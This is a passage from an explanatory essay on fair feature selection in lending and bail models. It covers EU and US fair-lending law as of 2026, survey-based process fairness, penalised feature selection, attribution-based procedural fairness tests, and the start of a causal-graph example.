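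The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling let insurers keep features that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. A car insurer can charge more for a powerful engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. This is close to a causal rule for proxies, and it would favour savings over postcode as an input.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment tools. Their providers must look for biases in their data that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against them. The Act doesn't list proxies that a lender must leave out. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) criticizes it for leaving the method undefined, and suggests training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, using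 its accuracy as a measure of how strong the proxies are.

A provider can't run that check without knowing people's protected attributes. The Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as race or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, then restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. In the United States, Regulation B similarly lets lenders collect some otherwise forbidden information to test themselves.

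### The American position in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can change what agencies enforce and how they write their rules.

The biggest change for lenders came in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Under the old commentary, the law might prohibit a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well. The new text says that the Act does not provide for this "effects test". It prohibits neutral criteria only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone chose or used them "with the intention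 of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis.

Under the new text, a strong correlation with race is not enough to make a feature unlawful. A lender can probably use postcode if it improves the model's predictions, unless the lender chose it to keep group B out. The word "advantaging" means the text could also apply to a lender that picks a feature to help group B. The bureau declined to say how much statistical evidence would prove intention, and left that to the courts.

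The bureau argues mainly that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the wording about effects found in the employment and housing statutes. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report in which senators told courts and agencies they could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact.

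The rule will mostly affect credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some business lending. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, and that state laws are unchanged.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the bureau over the rule in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They object to its removal of disparate impact, its narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and its new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

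Like the CFPB and other federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission no longer enforces disparate-impact claims. It stopped in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

Some states are resisting. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general maintained in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General) that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and enforceable, and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite an act of Congress. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that by early that month, California's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen the state's fair-lending enforcement.

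New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025. Lee (2026) reported in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* that the Mortgage Bankers Association's lawyers call them the most aggressive in the country. The association has asked a federal court to strike the rules down, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The suit applies the Scalia argument to a state's rules.

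### What a model builder can use

Whether a feature is lawful therefore depends on the product and the place. If group stands for race, the lender's three facts would probably fare as follows:

| Input | US credit card, under the federal credit Act | US mortgage, under the Fair Housing Act | Loan in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Postcode | Allowed, unless the lender means it to favour or harm a group | Vulnerable, because savings predicts better with a smaller gap | Vulnerable, for the same reason |
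| Savings | Allowed | Allowed, unless someone finds a better alternative | Allowed, if the lender can justify it |

The first column describes the regulator's current reading, and state law may be stricter. A bank that uses one model for cards and mortgages across the country would be wise to build it for the strictest rules it faces. Insurers have the same problem because most US states let them use sex to price car insurance, while the EU does not.

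The first column could also change, because courts ultimately decide what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means and a future bureau could restore the effects test. The Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A card lender that uses postcode today therefore has some protection for past decisions, but it would have to reconsider the feature as soon as the rule changed.

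## Can public judgment settle which features are fair to use?

Discrimination law lets lenders and courts use most of the facts they hold about a person without asking the public which ones to use. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues propose asking the public, and they define a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider all of its features fair to use.

If U is the set of people surveyed and U_f is the set who accept feature f, a list of features F scores

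process fairness(F) = |⋂ U_f| / |U|

where the intersection ⋂ runs over every feature in F, so that |⋂ U_f| counts the people who accept the whole list. Suppose five people judge three facts that a court could use to predict reoffending (the answers are invented):

| Person | Prior offences | Juvenile record | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | fair | fair | fair |
| Ben | fair | fair | fair |
| Cara | fair | fair | unfair |
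| Dev | fair | unfair | unfair |
| Eve | unfair | unfair | unfair |

Only Ana and Ben accept all three features, so a model that uses all three features scores 2/5, or 40%. A model that uses prior offences alone scores 80%, and one that adds the juvenile record scores 60%.

People may change their minds once they learn how a feature affects the predictions, so the score has three versions. The version above uses the answers people give before they learn this. For the accuracy version, people say whether a feature would be fair to use if it made predictions more accurate, and this answer replaces the original one for features that improve accuracy. The disparity version does the same for features that widen the difference in error rates between groups. If age improves accuracy and Cara would accept it for that reason, the accuracy score is 3/5. If age also widens the difference in error rates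 and Ben would reject it for that reason, the disparity score is 1/5.

The builder measures these effects from the data instead of asking people to guess them. This approach is based on the view that people are good at judging whether a fact is private or freely chosen, but bad at predicting how using it will affect decisions.

### What people accepted

US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, answered the three questions with a yes or no. Two hundred workers judged each feature. The questions left "fair" undefined so that workers would use their own sense of the word. Nine of the features came from ProPublica's file on Florida defendants whom COMPAS had scored. Another 30 came from New York police records of stop-and-frisk searches in 2011, where the task was to predict whether someone was carrying an illegal weapon.

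For the Florida defendants, workers thought it fairest to use prior offences and the current charge, followed by juvenile offences, with age, sex and race last. The New York answers were similar, with suspicion of a violent crime at the top, "acting furtively" lower down, and sex and race near the bottom. The order was much the same in all three versions of the score. Scores rose if a feature improved accuracy and fell considerably if it widened disparity.

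*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) reports figures from a survey of 100 workers by Grgić-Hlača's group. Only 21% thought it fair to use race to predict a defendant's risk before trial, but 42% did if it made the prediction more accurate. For gender, the figures were 26% and 55%, so a narrow majority of these workers would apparently have agreed with the Wisconsin court about COMPAS's use of sex.

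Very conservative workers accepted more of the features than very liberal workers did. Learning that a feature widened disparity also reduced liberals' acceptance of it much more than conservatives'.

### Searching for the best list

A builder who adopts this score wants the most accurate model whose unfairness, meaning one minus its process fairness, stays within some limit t. For a list of features S, the problem is to

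maximise acc(S) subject to unf(S) ≤ t

With nine features, a computer can try all 512 possible lists. With 30 there are more than a billion.

A shortcut exists because unfairness is submodular, which means that adding a feature to a long list raises unfairness by no more than adding it to a shorter list contained in the long one. In the example, three of the five people drop out when age is the only feature. Two drop out when age is added to prior offences, and only Cara drops out when it is added to prior offences and the juvenile record. The same pattern holds in any survey, because anyone who drops out when a feature joins the long list must have accepted everything already on it, so they would also have dropped out when the feature joined the shorter list.

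Accuracy follows a roughly similar pattern, since each extra feature tends to help less than the one before. Fast approximate methods already existed for problems of this kind. The one used here assigns each feature a fixed amount of unfairness, picks the best list within the unfairness limit, recalculates the amounts and repeats. Its mathematical guarantees don't strictly apply, because accuracy fits the pattern only approximately. But on both datasets it came very close to the best list found by exhaustive search, although for New York that search was feasible on only 16 of the 30 features.

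Computing is therefore not the obstacle. Someone still has to choose t, and the survey doesn't do that for them.

### What the accepted lists cost

In the COMPAS data, accuracy depends on the choice of t. If t is zero, no features are selected and the model makes the same prediction for everyone. Accuracy rises sharply once the limit is loose enough to allow prior offences, then gradually as the current charge and juvenile felonies are added. At a limit of 55%, the search adds age and drops every earlier feature except prior offences, and accuracy rises sharply again. Loosening the limit further barely helps.

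Under a 55% limit, up to 55% of people may object to at least one input on the list. If at least half of the public had to accept every input, the court could not use age. All 512 models were between roughly 54% and 68% accurate, so losing a strong predictor matters.

The researchers also checked whether a fair process led to fair outcomes. A false positive is a defendant wrongly predicted to reoffend, and a false negative is one wrongly predicted not to. For each error rate, they took the difference between white and non-white defendants, then added the two differences to get a number between 0 (equal error rates) and 2. On both datasets, every list of features with high process fairness had a small total difference. Some lists that most people rejected also had small differences.

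Part of this result is automatic. A model that uses no features has perfect process fairness, and because it predicts the same thing for everyone, it makes the same errors in every group. The authors think the rest arose because the features people accepted in these datasets carried little information about race. They don't expect this to hold in general.

The loan example shows how public judgment can fail. Suppose everyone accepts savings as an input and the lender uses nothing else, so its process fairness is 100%. Among applicants who would have repaid, the lender still refuses 5% of group A and 32% of group B. Among those who would have defaulted, it approves 45% of group A and 8% of group B. The difference in errors is 0.64 on the authors' scale.

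### Why people accept a feature

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for the reasons behind such judgments. They asked 576 people in the United States about ten topics from the questionnaire that COMPAS uses. These are the answers of the 196 who were crowd workers (the rest were neutral):

| Topic | Fair to use for bail | Unfair |
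|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

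A majority rejected half of the topics, although none of them records race or sex. People evidently object to much more than discrimination.

Respondents also rated each topic on eight properties. Four were reliability, relevance, privacy and personal control. The other four were causal: whether the thing recorded can cause someone to break bail, whether using it can cause a vicious cycle, whether using it can harm protected groups, and whether belonging to such a group can cause the thing recorded.

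A simple statistical model used only these ratings to predict whether a person would call a topic fair. It was right 88% of the time for the crowd workers and 87% for a sample chosen to resemble the US population. The authors infer that people mostly reason alike about fairness and disagree about the facts. If so, better evidence about causes might settle disputes that look moral, as the strong reading of the causal proposal requires.

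Other results from the same survey give less support to that reading. People disagreed more about the causal properties than about relevance, reliability or privacy, and they disagreed most about the two that involve protected groups. According to the paper, causal methods often start from a single agreed graph, and such agreement would be hard to get. The two properties involving protected groups also made no detectable difference to whether people called a topic fair, once the model took the other ratings into account. The arrow from group to savings, which is central to the loan example, may matter less to the public than to researchers.

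Relevance mattered most. Each extra point for relevance on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" answer by 2.47, raising a 50% chance to 71%. An extra point for causing the outcome multiplied the odds by 1.29, raising a 50% chance to 56%.

But "relevant" may mean little more than "fair". Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, repeated the study with 2,157 workers, covering bail and five other kinds of decision, including loans and insurance. The ratings again predicted people's judgments, but less accurately. For bail, the predictions were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the original study, excluding neutral answers from both. A model trained on one kind of decision was right about 80% of the time on another.

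Relevance alone often predicted as well as all eight properties together. Albach therefore ran another survey that replaced relevance with a more specific property, whether the feature makes decisions more accurate. Predictions became slightly worse for most kinds of decision, which suggests that some people had used "relevant" to mean "fair". Belief in a feature's accuracy still usually predicted people's judgments better than the other seven properties combined. One exception was non-white respondents' judgments of hospital decisions, where the best single predictor was whether a feature causes the outcome.

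In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) found that people don't accept data just because it improves accuracy, which suggests that asking them would do more than repeat the lender's own criterion. In a nationally representative US survey about car insurers and lenders, respondents learned that the data in question did predict insurance claims or loan defaults. They still drew strong moral distinctions between credit scores, browsing history, house moves and other kinds of information. When they explained their views in their own words, they looked for a logical relation between the data and the outcome. They also objected to categories that group morally different people together. A count of house moves, for example, doesn't distinguish someone who moved three times to escape a violent partner from someone who moved three times to avoid paying rent.

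The two studies are compatible if people doubt that a feature improves accuracy when they can't see why it should. Kiviat's respondents seem to have wanted something close to a causal link from the feature to the outcome. Many would probably accept savings more readily than postcode for that reason, even without seeing a causal graph.

### Whose judgment counts

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not claim that crowd workers are the right people to ask, and say that a builder could survey domain experts or anyone else. That is a fair defence of the method, but people must then settle whose judgment should decide which features are used.

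Judgments of fairness vary with politics. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) asked 329 people in the US to rate, on a seven-point scale, how fair it is to use each of eight COMPAS features. Ratings rose by about a quarter of a point with each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or roughly one point over all four steps. Yet people of different politics ranked the features in almost the same order. They could probably agree on which feature a court should give up first, but not on how many. The survey is therefore more useful for ranking features than for setting t.

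Ratings also differed by experience. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower, though attending may not have caused the difference. They made up only 15% of the sample, even though the researchers had tried to recruit people with experience of crime and the courts. If all of them rejected the use of juvenile records and everyone else accepted it, 85% of the sample would still approve. The researchers respond that bodies overseeing algorithms should include people with direct experience of the decision. Those people could then make their case, but the majority could still outvote them if the body decided by a simple headcount.

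The same problem arises between racial groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants of all political views and races approved of an algorithm that ignored group membership and condemned one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals liked it as much as the neutral algorithm, while conservatives disliked it as much as the one that favoured privileged groups. For bail, minorities approved of it and the dominant racial group did not. A vote on whether a court may use race to help minorities would probably go the way the larger group wants.

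Participants' views of these algorithms did not change when they read that the system had long treated some groups unjustly. In Nyarko and colleagues' experiments, however, a two-paragraph explanation did change people's views. Most people at first opposed using race or gender to predict a defendant's risk. Some then read that leaving out this information could put more Black or female defendants in jail. For instance, a tool that ignores gender overestimates the risk that women will reoffend. Support for using race and gender rose substantially, by similar amounts among the general public, computer scientists and lawyers.

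The difference may be that Nyarko and colleagues described a specific harm from leaving the information out, while Lima and colleagues described injustice in general. Either way, many people who object to an input are guessing about outcomes. If researchers ask only whether race is fair to use, they will record that guess as a principle. The accuracy and disparity questions partly address this, but neither refers to the harm that omitting a feature can do to the group the omission was meant to protect.

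Most of the evidence also comes from one country. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of 39 studies, found that 23 took place in the United States and almost all the rest in other Western democracies. Eleven of the 39 concerned criminal justice.

### Features judged one at a time

The score combines answers about individual features, and nobody judges the list as a whole. Someone might think it fair for a lender to know about any one website she visits, but not about her whole browsing history. The intersection would still count her as accepting all of it. The score can also undercount acceptance. Someone might object to a court using a juvenile record alone, but accept it if the court also knows the defendant's age and so can ignore offences from decades ago.

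Long lists also score badly even when each item is popular. If 95% of people accept each of ten features, and no one objects to more than one, only half of the public accepts the whole list. A builder could raise the score by merging several facts into one vaguely named feature.

The accuracy and disparity versions have a related weakness. The authors measure each feature's effect by adding it to an empty list of features, so a feature can get credit for accuracy it would not add to any realistic model. In the loan example, postcode helps predict repayment only if the lender doesn't know the applicant's savings. The authors report that other reasonable ways of measuring the effects gave similar results on their data.

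People can answer harder questions about fairness than yes-or-no ones. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model. They chose which features to check for unequal outcomes, how to measure the inequality, and how much of it to tolerate. They looked well beyond legally protected features such as age and gender, chose different measures for different features, and set stricter limits than experts usually do. The study is small and concerns outcomes rather than the choice of inputs, but a similar exercise could let people judge a whole list of inputs after seeing its effects.

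Few researchers have developed the idea into new measures. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 measures of fairness, only four of which concern process. Three of those are the versions of the 2018 score, which gives two models with the same inputs the same result even if they use those inputs differently.

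## Can software find and remove unfair features without a causal model?

Surveys are slow, and a builder would need a new one for every new set of features. Software can choose features from the data alone, a process called feature selection, which builders already use to make models more accurate or cheaper to run. One common method, forward selection, starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the feature that most improves a score, until no addition helps. Backward selection starts with every feature and drops them one at a time.

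Selecting features for accuracy alone can make a model less fair than using all of them. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) found that keeping only the most useful features often increased unfairness on three standard datasets, which covered German credit, US incomes and bank marketing. With fewer features left, the ones that carried unfairness could dominate the result. A method that removed features only if they failed a statistical test showed little or no bias.

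### Adding a penalty for unfairness

Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, changed the score. At each step, their method adds the feature that gives the highest value of

accuracy − w × unfairness

where the builder chooses w, the unfairness weight. They measure accuracy by AUC, which in the loan example is the probability that the model ranks a random applicant who would repay above a random applicant who would default. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

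Suppose the lender has no features yet and measures unfairness as the difference between the groups' approval rates. It can add savings, postcode, or a newly bought record of whether applicants pay their phone bills on time (the phone-bill figures are invented):

| First feature | AUC | Gap in approval rates | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
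| Savings | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Postcode | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| Phone bills | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The lender adds savings at a weight of 0 and phone bills at a weight of 1, and the choice switches at a weight of about 0.43. At a weight of 1, using savings scores worse than using no features at all.

Belitz and colleagues tried five weights between 0 and 4 on three public datasets and a simulated one, with six statistical measures of unfairness and three types of model. Unfairness fell as the weight rose for most pairings of measure and model. In a few of the 72 combinations of dataset, measure and model, unfairness was low from the start, and changing the weight affected neither unfairness nor accuracy. In the others, accuracy fell along with unfairness, generally in proportion.

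### Does the penalty make the process fair?

The method aims at procedural fairness, but its penalty measures outcomes. The best evidence that it also improves the process is that it selected unfair features and protected attributes less often when the penalty had a higher weight. But a lender isn't allowed to use group at all, so the builder would still have to ban it separately.

An outcome penalty can make software more likely to choose unfair features. Suppose the lender's list already includes postcode, which counts against group B. Adding another proxy that counts against group A, for an equally poor reason, would narrow the gap in approvals, so the software would be more likely to add it. Similarly, a search that penalised differences in errors might add sex to a reoffending tool's list, because leaving it out makes the tool overestimate women's risk.

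The penalty also counts against savings, even though savings influence repayment. Whether savings should be penalized depends on how the gap in savings arose and whether the lender may act on it, but the score includes neither. *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (Ling, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes the related objection that a combined score can't explain the causal relationship between the features and the protected attribute, and proposes selecting features by causal tests instead.

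Someone who cares only about equal outcomes can reasonably dismiss these objections, because the method needs no causal graph and requires the builder to state how much accuracy a given reduction in unfairness is worth. This argument supports the method only as a way to achieve outcome fairness.

### Measuring what each feature reveals

Another approach scores a feature by the information it carries. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

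I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, measured in bits, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Whether a random loan applicant will repay has 0.72 bits, because 80% repay. Knowing her savings reduces this to 0.50, so savings carries 0.22 bits of information about repayment. The same calculation works for group:

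| Feature | Information about repayment | Information about group |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.22 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Postcode | 0.02 bits | 0.42 bits |

Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, use a method of this kind as a simple baseline for comparison with more elaborate ones. The method ranks features by how well they predict the outcome, and again by how well they predict the protected attribute. A setting called λ controls the balance between the two rankings, from 0, where only the first counts, to 1, where only the second does. Each ranking depends mostly on a feature's importance in a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and to a small extent on mutual information.

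Ranked by mutual information alone, savings beats postcode at every value of λ, because it reveals more about repayment and less about group. The causal graph gave the same answer. But the ranking penalises savings for its 0.15 bits of information about group, regardless of how that link arose. At λ = 1, a feature that reveals nothing about group, such as the day of the week on which someone applied, ranks highest even if it is useless for predicting repayment. The ranking also scores features one at a time, so it can miss a set like the browsing history, whose items are revealing only in combination.

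Other scores start from a trained model. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) measures a feature's effect on fairness by removing it or shuffling its values among people. If the lender decides by postcode, shuffling the postcodes almost eliminates the 64-point gap in approvals. This shows which feature produces the gap, but not whether the lender is entitled to use it.

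### Fairness in how a model uses its inputs

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, argue that a fair process depends on how a model uses its inputs. They call a model procedurally fair if it applies similar reasoning to similar people from different groups.

They represent the reasoning by feature attributions, which they mostly calculate with SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature moves a prediction from the average. Suppose a lender predicts each applicant's chance of repaying by starting at 42%, then adding 50 points for savings and 6 for belonging to group A, and the average prediction is 80%. A group A applicant with savings gets 98%, of which SHAP attributes +15 points to savings and +3 to group. A group B applicant with savings gets 92%, with +15 for savings and −3 for group. The two applicants therefore have different attributions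 even though they differ only in group.

To test a whole model, the researchers pick 50 people at random from one group and pair each with the most similar person in the other. They do the same starting from the other group, which makes 100 pairs. They calculate everyone's attributions and measure the overall distance between the two groups' attributions. Then they repeatedly shuffle the group labels and record how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. That proportion, a p-value, is the model's score. If it is 0.05 or less, they call the model procedurally unfair.

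A p-value shows whether a test has detected a difference, not how large the difference is. With too few pairs, an unfair model can pass the test. In the paper's experiments, the measure became reliable at detecting unfair models only as the number of pairs grew.

Pairing people by their features also makes the measure miss some proxies. If the lender decides by postcode alone, the measure pairs a Dockside applicant from group A with one from group B, and the lender's reasoning about them is identical. The model gets a perfect score despite the 64-point gap in approvals. The measure should work better on a proxy so strong that similar people can't be found in both groups. In the US income data, for example, it can't match a man recorded as a husband with a woman recorded as one.

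### The COMPAS counterexample

Wang and colleagues use COMPAS data to argue against judging a process by its list of inputs, as the survey-based score does. They trained a small neural network to predict reoffending from seven features, including race, without fairness correction. Its average score over ten runs was 0.619, far above the 0.05 threshold, and the attributions for race favored neither group. They conclude that a model can use an unfair feature without having an unfair process.

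The same network's rates of predicted reoffending for African-American defendants and for everyone else differed by 24 percentage points, and its error rates differed too. Since the test did not detect different reasoning, the gap may come from differences in the other features, such as prior offences, or from proxies that the pairing conceals.

The counterexample works only for someone who accepts that fair process means consistent reasoning. A person who objects to a court considering race at all would still object to this network, and a lender that used race this way would still break the law.

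### Finding the unfair features and repairing the model

To find the source of a problem, Wang and colleagues run the same comparison on each feature's attributions separately and call a feature unfair if the p-value is 0.05 or less. They then try two repairs. The first deletes the unfair features and trains a new model. The second trains the existing model further, with a penalty on how strongly its errors respond to small changes in the unfair features, so that it relies on them less.

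They tested all of this on eight real datasets and a synthetic one. For each, they built one model that they expected to be fair and one that they expected to be unfair. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each repair cost the unfair model:

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Fair model's score | Unfair model's score | Unfair features found, on average | Accuracy lost by deleting | Accuracy lost by retaining and penalising |
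|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.943 | 0.012 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Dutch (sex) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| LSAT (race) | 0.990 | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| COMPAS (race) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| German (sex) | 0.525 | 0.000 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| KDD (sex) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Bank (marital status) | 0.994 | 0.001 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Default (sex) | 0.993 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
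| Synthetic | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The fair German model seems to have scored low because there was too little data. The test set had only 200 people, so the people in each pair weren't very similar. Drawing pairs from all 1,000 people raised the score to 0.708. The researchers recommend using at least 1,000 people, or creating artificial matches when there are fewer.

On the synthetic data, the method found the protected attribute and its proxy in every run. On the Adult dataset of US incomes, it always found sex and "relationship", the feature that records whether someone is a husband or wife. It found working hours and race only in some runs, so an auditor who repeated the test might get a different list.

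Both repairs raised the procedural score on every dataset and narrowed the gaps in outcomes. Deleting features lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, and penalising them lowered it by 1.8. Penalising features keeps the decisions closer to those of the original model, which matters to a builder who has already tested and approved that model.

The clean separation between fair and unfair models is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers resampled four of the datasets to make them more unequal, and for COMPAS and LSAT they trained the model to produce unequal outcomes. They also confirmed that each unfair model was unfair by using attributions for the protected attribute, the same kind of attributions the measure uses to detect unfairness. The results show that the measure catches blatant cases, but subtle proxies in ordinary models are harder to detect.

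A 2025 follow-up from the same group, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, builds the measure into training, so that a model learns consistent reasoning from the start.

### Same decision, different reasons

Two papers by Gideon Popoola and John Sheppard also train models to reason consistently. Both use integrated gradients, an attribution method that moves gradually from a reference point to the person's actual features and adds up each feature's effect on the prediction along the way.

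Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, explain each prediction twice. One explanation compares the person with the average member of group A who had the same actual outcome, and the other does the same for group B. Training penalises any difference between the two explanations. On German credit data, this cut the average difference from 0.190 to 0.066, and the results on income and bank-marketing data were similar. Accuracy barely changed. The COMPAS results are harder to trust because the models there were implausibly accurate. Across 140 trained models, the gap in error rates explained only 6% of the variation in the difference between explanations, so checking outcomes reveals little about that difference.

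But the two explanations can differ even if a model treats everyone alike. Suppose the lender adds 50 points for savings and ignores group. Among applicants who repay, 95% of group A and 68% of group B have savings. Having savings then adds 2.5 points to an applicant's prediction compared with the average for group A, and 16 points compared with the average for group B. The method rescales attributions before comparing them, so this difference wouldn't matter if savings were the only input, but it could if there are several.

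Popoola and Sheppard warn against comparing explanations that use different reference points in their later credit paper, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*. In their example, one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and another earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. Income appears to count for 10 units for the first applicant and 7 for the second, although the model weighs it identically for both. The warning seems to apply to their earlier method too.

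The credit paper therefore uses one reference point for each pair of people. It pairs each applicant with someone from the other group who has similar finances and the same actual outcome, then measures how far apart their attributions are. The table shows how many people got the same prediction as their match but by different reasoning:

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Five models corrected for outcomes | Model trained for consistent reasoning |
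|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 68% | 68–92% | 17% |
| US incomes | 68% | 67–93% | 1% |
| US mortgages, 2024 | 51% | 50–53% | 1% |
| Synthetic | 39% | 39–99% | 30% |

Some corrections for outcomes made the reasoning less consistent, apparently because they forced the predictions to agree without changing the reasons behind them. The exact percentages are less informative because they depend on how far apart two explanations must be to count as different, and the paper doesn't specify a cut-off.

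The paper also suggests that consistent reasoning may lead naturally to fair outcomes. On the German data, penalising inconsistent reasoning alone eliminated the gap in error rates. This result is probably less impressive than it sounds, because a model that approved everyone would also have no gap. About 70% of the borrowers in that dataset are good risks, so such a model would have an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.8235, exactly the score the paper reports.

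This method would catch the lender that decides by postcode. It would pair applicants by savings and repayment, leaving out postcode. In about 84% of pairs the two people would live in different places, so their attributions would differ. This works only because someone has already ruled that postcode is not a legitimate financial feature. Experts have to supply the list of legitimate features, and the paper acknowledges that a different list could produce different matches and scores. The software can therefore run without a causal graph, but people still have to make much of the judgment that using a graph would require.

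### Can anyone trust the attributions?

All of these measures assume that attributions describe how a model works. In 2020, Dimanov and colleagues showed how to alter a trained model so that its attribution for a protected attribute falls almost to zero while its performance stays much the same. The altered models still produced unfair outcomes. A builder could use this technique to pass an audit.

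Wang and colleagues agree that the attribution for the protected attribute alone can't show that a model is fair, because the model may be using proxies, so their measure compares the attributions for every feature. They also argue that reducing a protected attribute's influence does improve the process. Their second repair applies an adapted version of Dimanov's technique to every unfair feature they detect.

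The repair directly reduces the model's sensitivity to certain features, which is close to what attributions measure, so a better score might partly mean that the repair hid the model's use of those features. The other results count partly against this explanation. If the repair had only hidden that use, accuracy and the gaps in outcomes should have stayed about the same, but both fell. An auditor could check by deleting the features and training a new model, since a model can't use a feature it never receives.

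The choice of attribution method could also matter. Wang and colleagues compared SHAP with integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method, and the resulting fairness scores were almost perfectly correlated on all nine datasets. But they compared the methods only on logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The three methods are almost bound to agree on a model that simple. They could disagree more on neural networks, which the researchers used for their main results.

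Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that another attribution method might produce a different assessment of the same credit model, and they leave that comparison to future work. They also do not determine when their scores would agree with a causal measure of how group membership affects a decision.

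## How does a causal graph separate permitted from forbidden influence?

Causal definitions of fairness concern the paths in a causal graph through which group membership affects a decision. Someone decides which paths are permitted, and the definition requires that group membership have no influence through any other path.

Suppose the lender's loan officers used to score applicants by hand, and the lender now wants a model to replace them. Let G be 0 for group A and 1 for group B (all the figures are invented):

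savings = 10 − 4G + U_S

postcode score = 5 − 2G + U_P

credit score = savings + 2 × postcode score − G

The noise terms U_S and U_P stand for everything other than group that affects an applicant's savings and where she lives, and each averages zero in both groups. The last term is the point the officers took off everyone in group B, which is open prejudice.

Group A averages 20 and group B averages 11. The equations divide the gap of −9 among three routes:

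| Route | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group → savings → credit score | −4 × 1 | −4 |
| Group → postcode → credit score | −2 × 2 | −4 |
| Group → credit score | −1 | −1 |

If the lender crossed out the last term and changed nothing else, the gap would shrink to −8. But a lender that deletes the group column will normally retrain its model on the old scores, and the model can then recover part of the missing point from the other columns. Suppose the groups are the same size, U_S has a standard deviation of 4 and U_P has one of 1. The linear model that best reproduces the old scores from savings and postcode alone is

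1.03 × savings + 2.22 × postcode score + a constant

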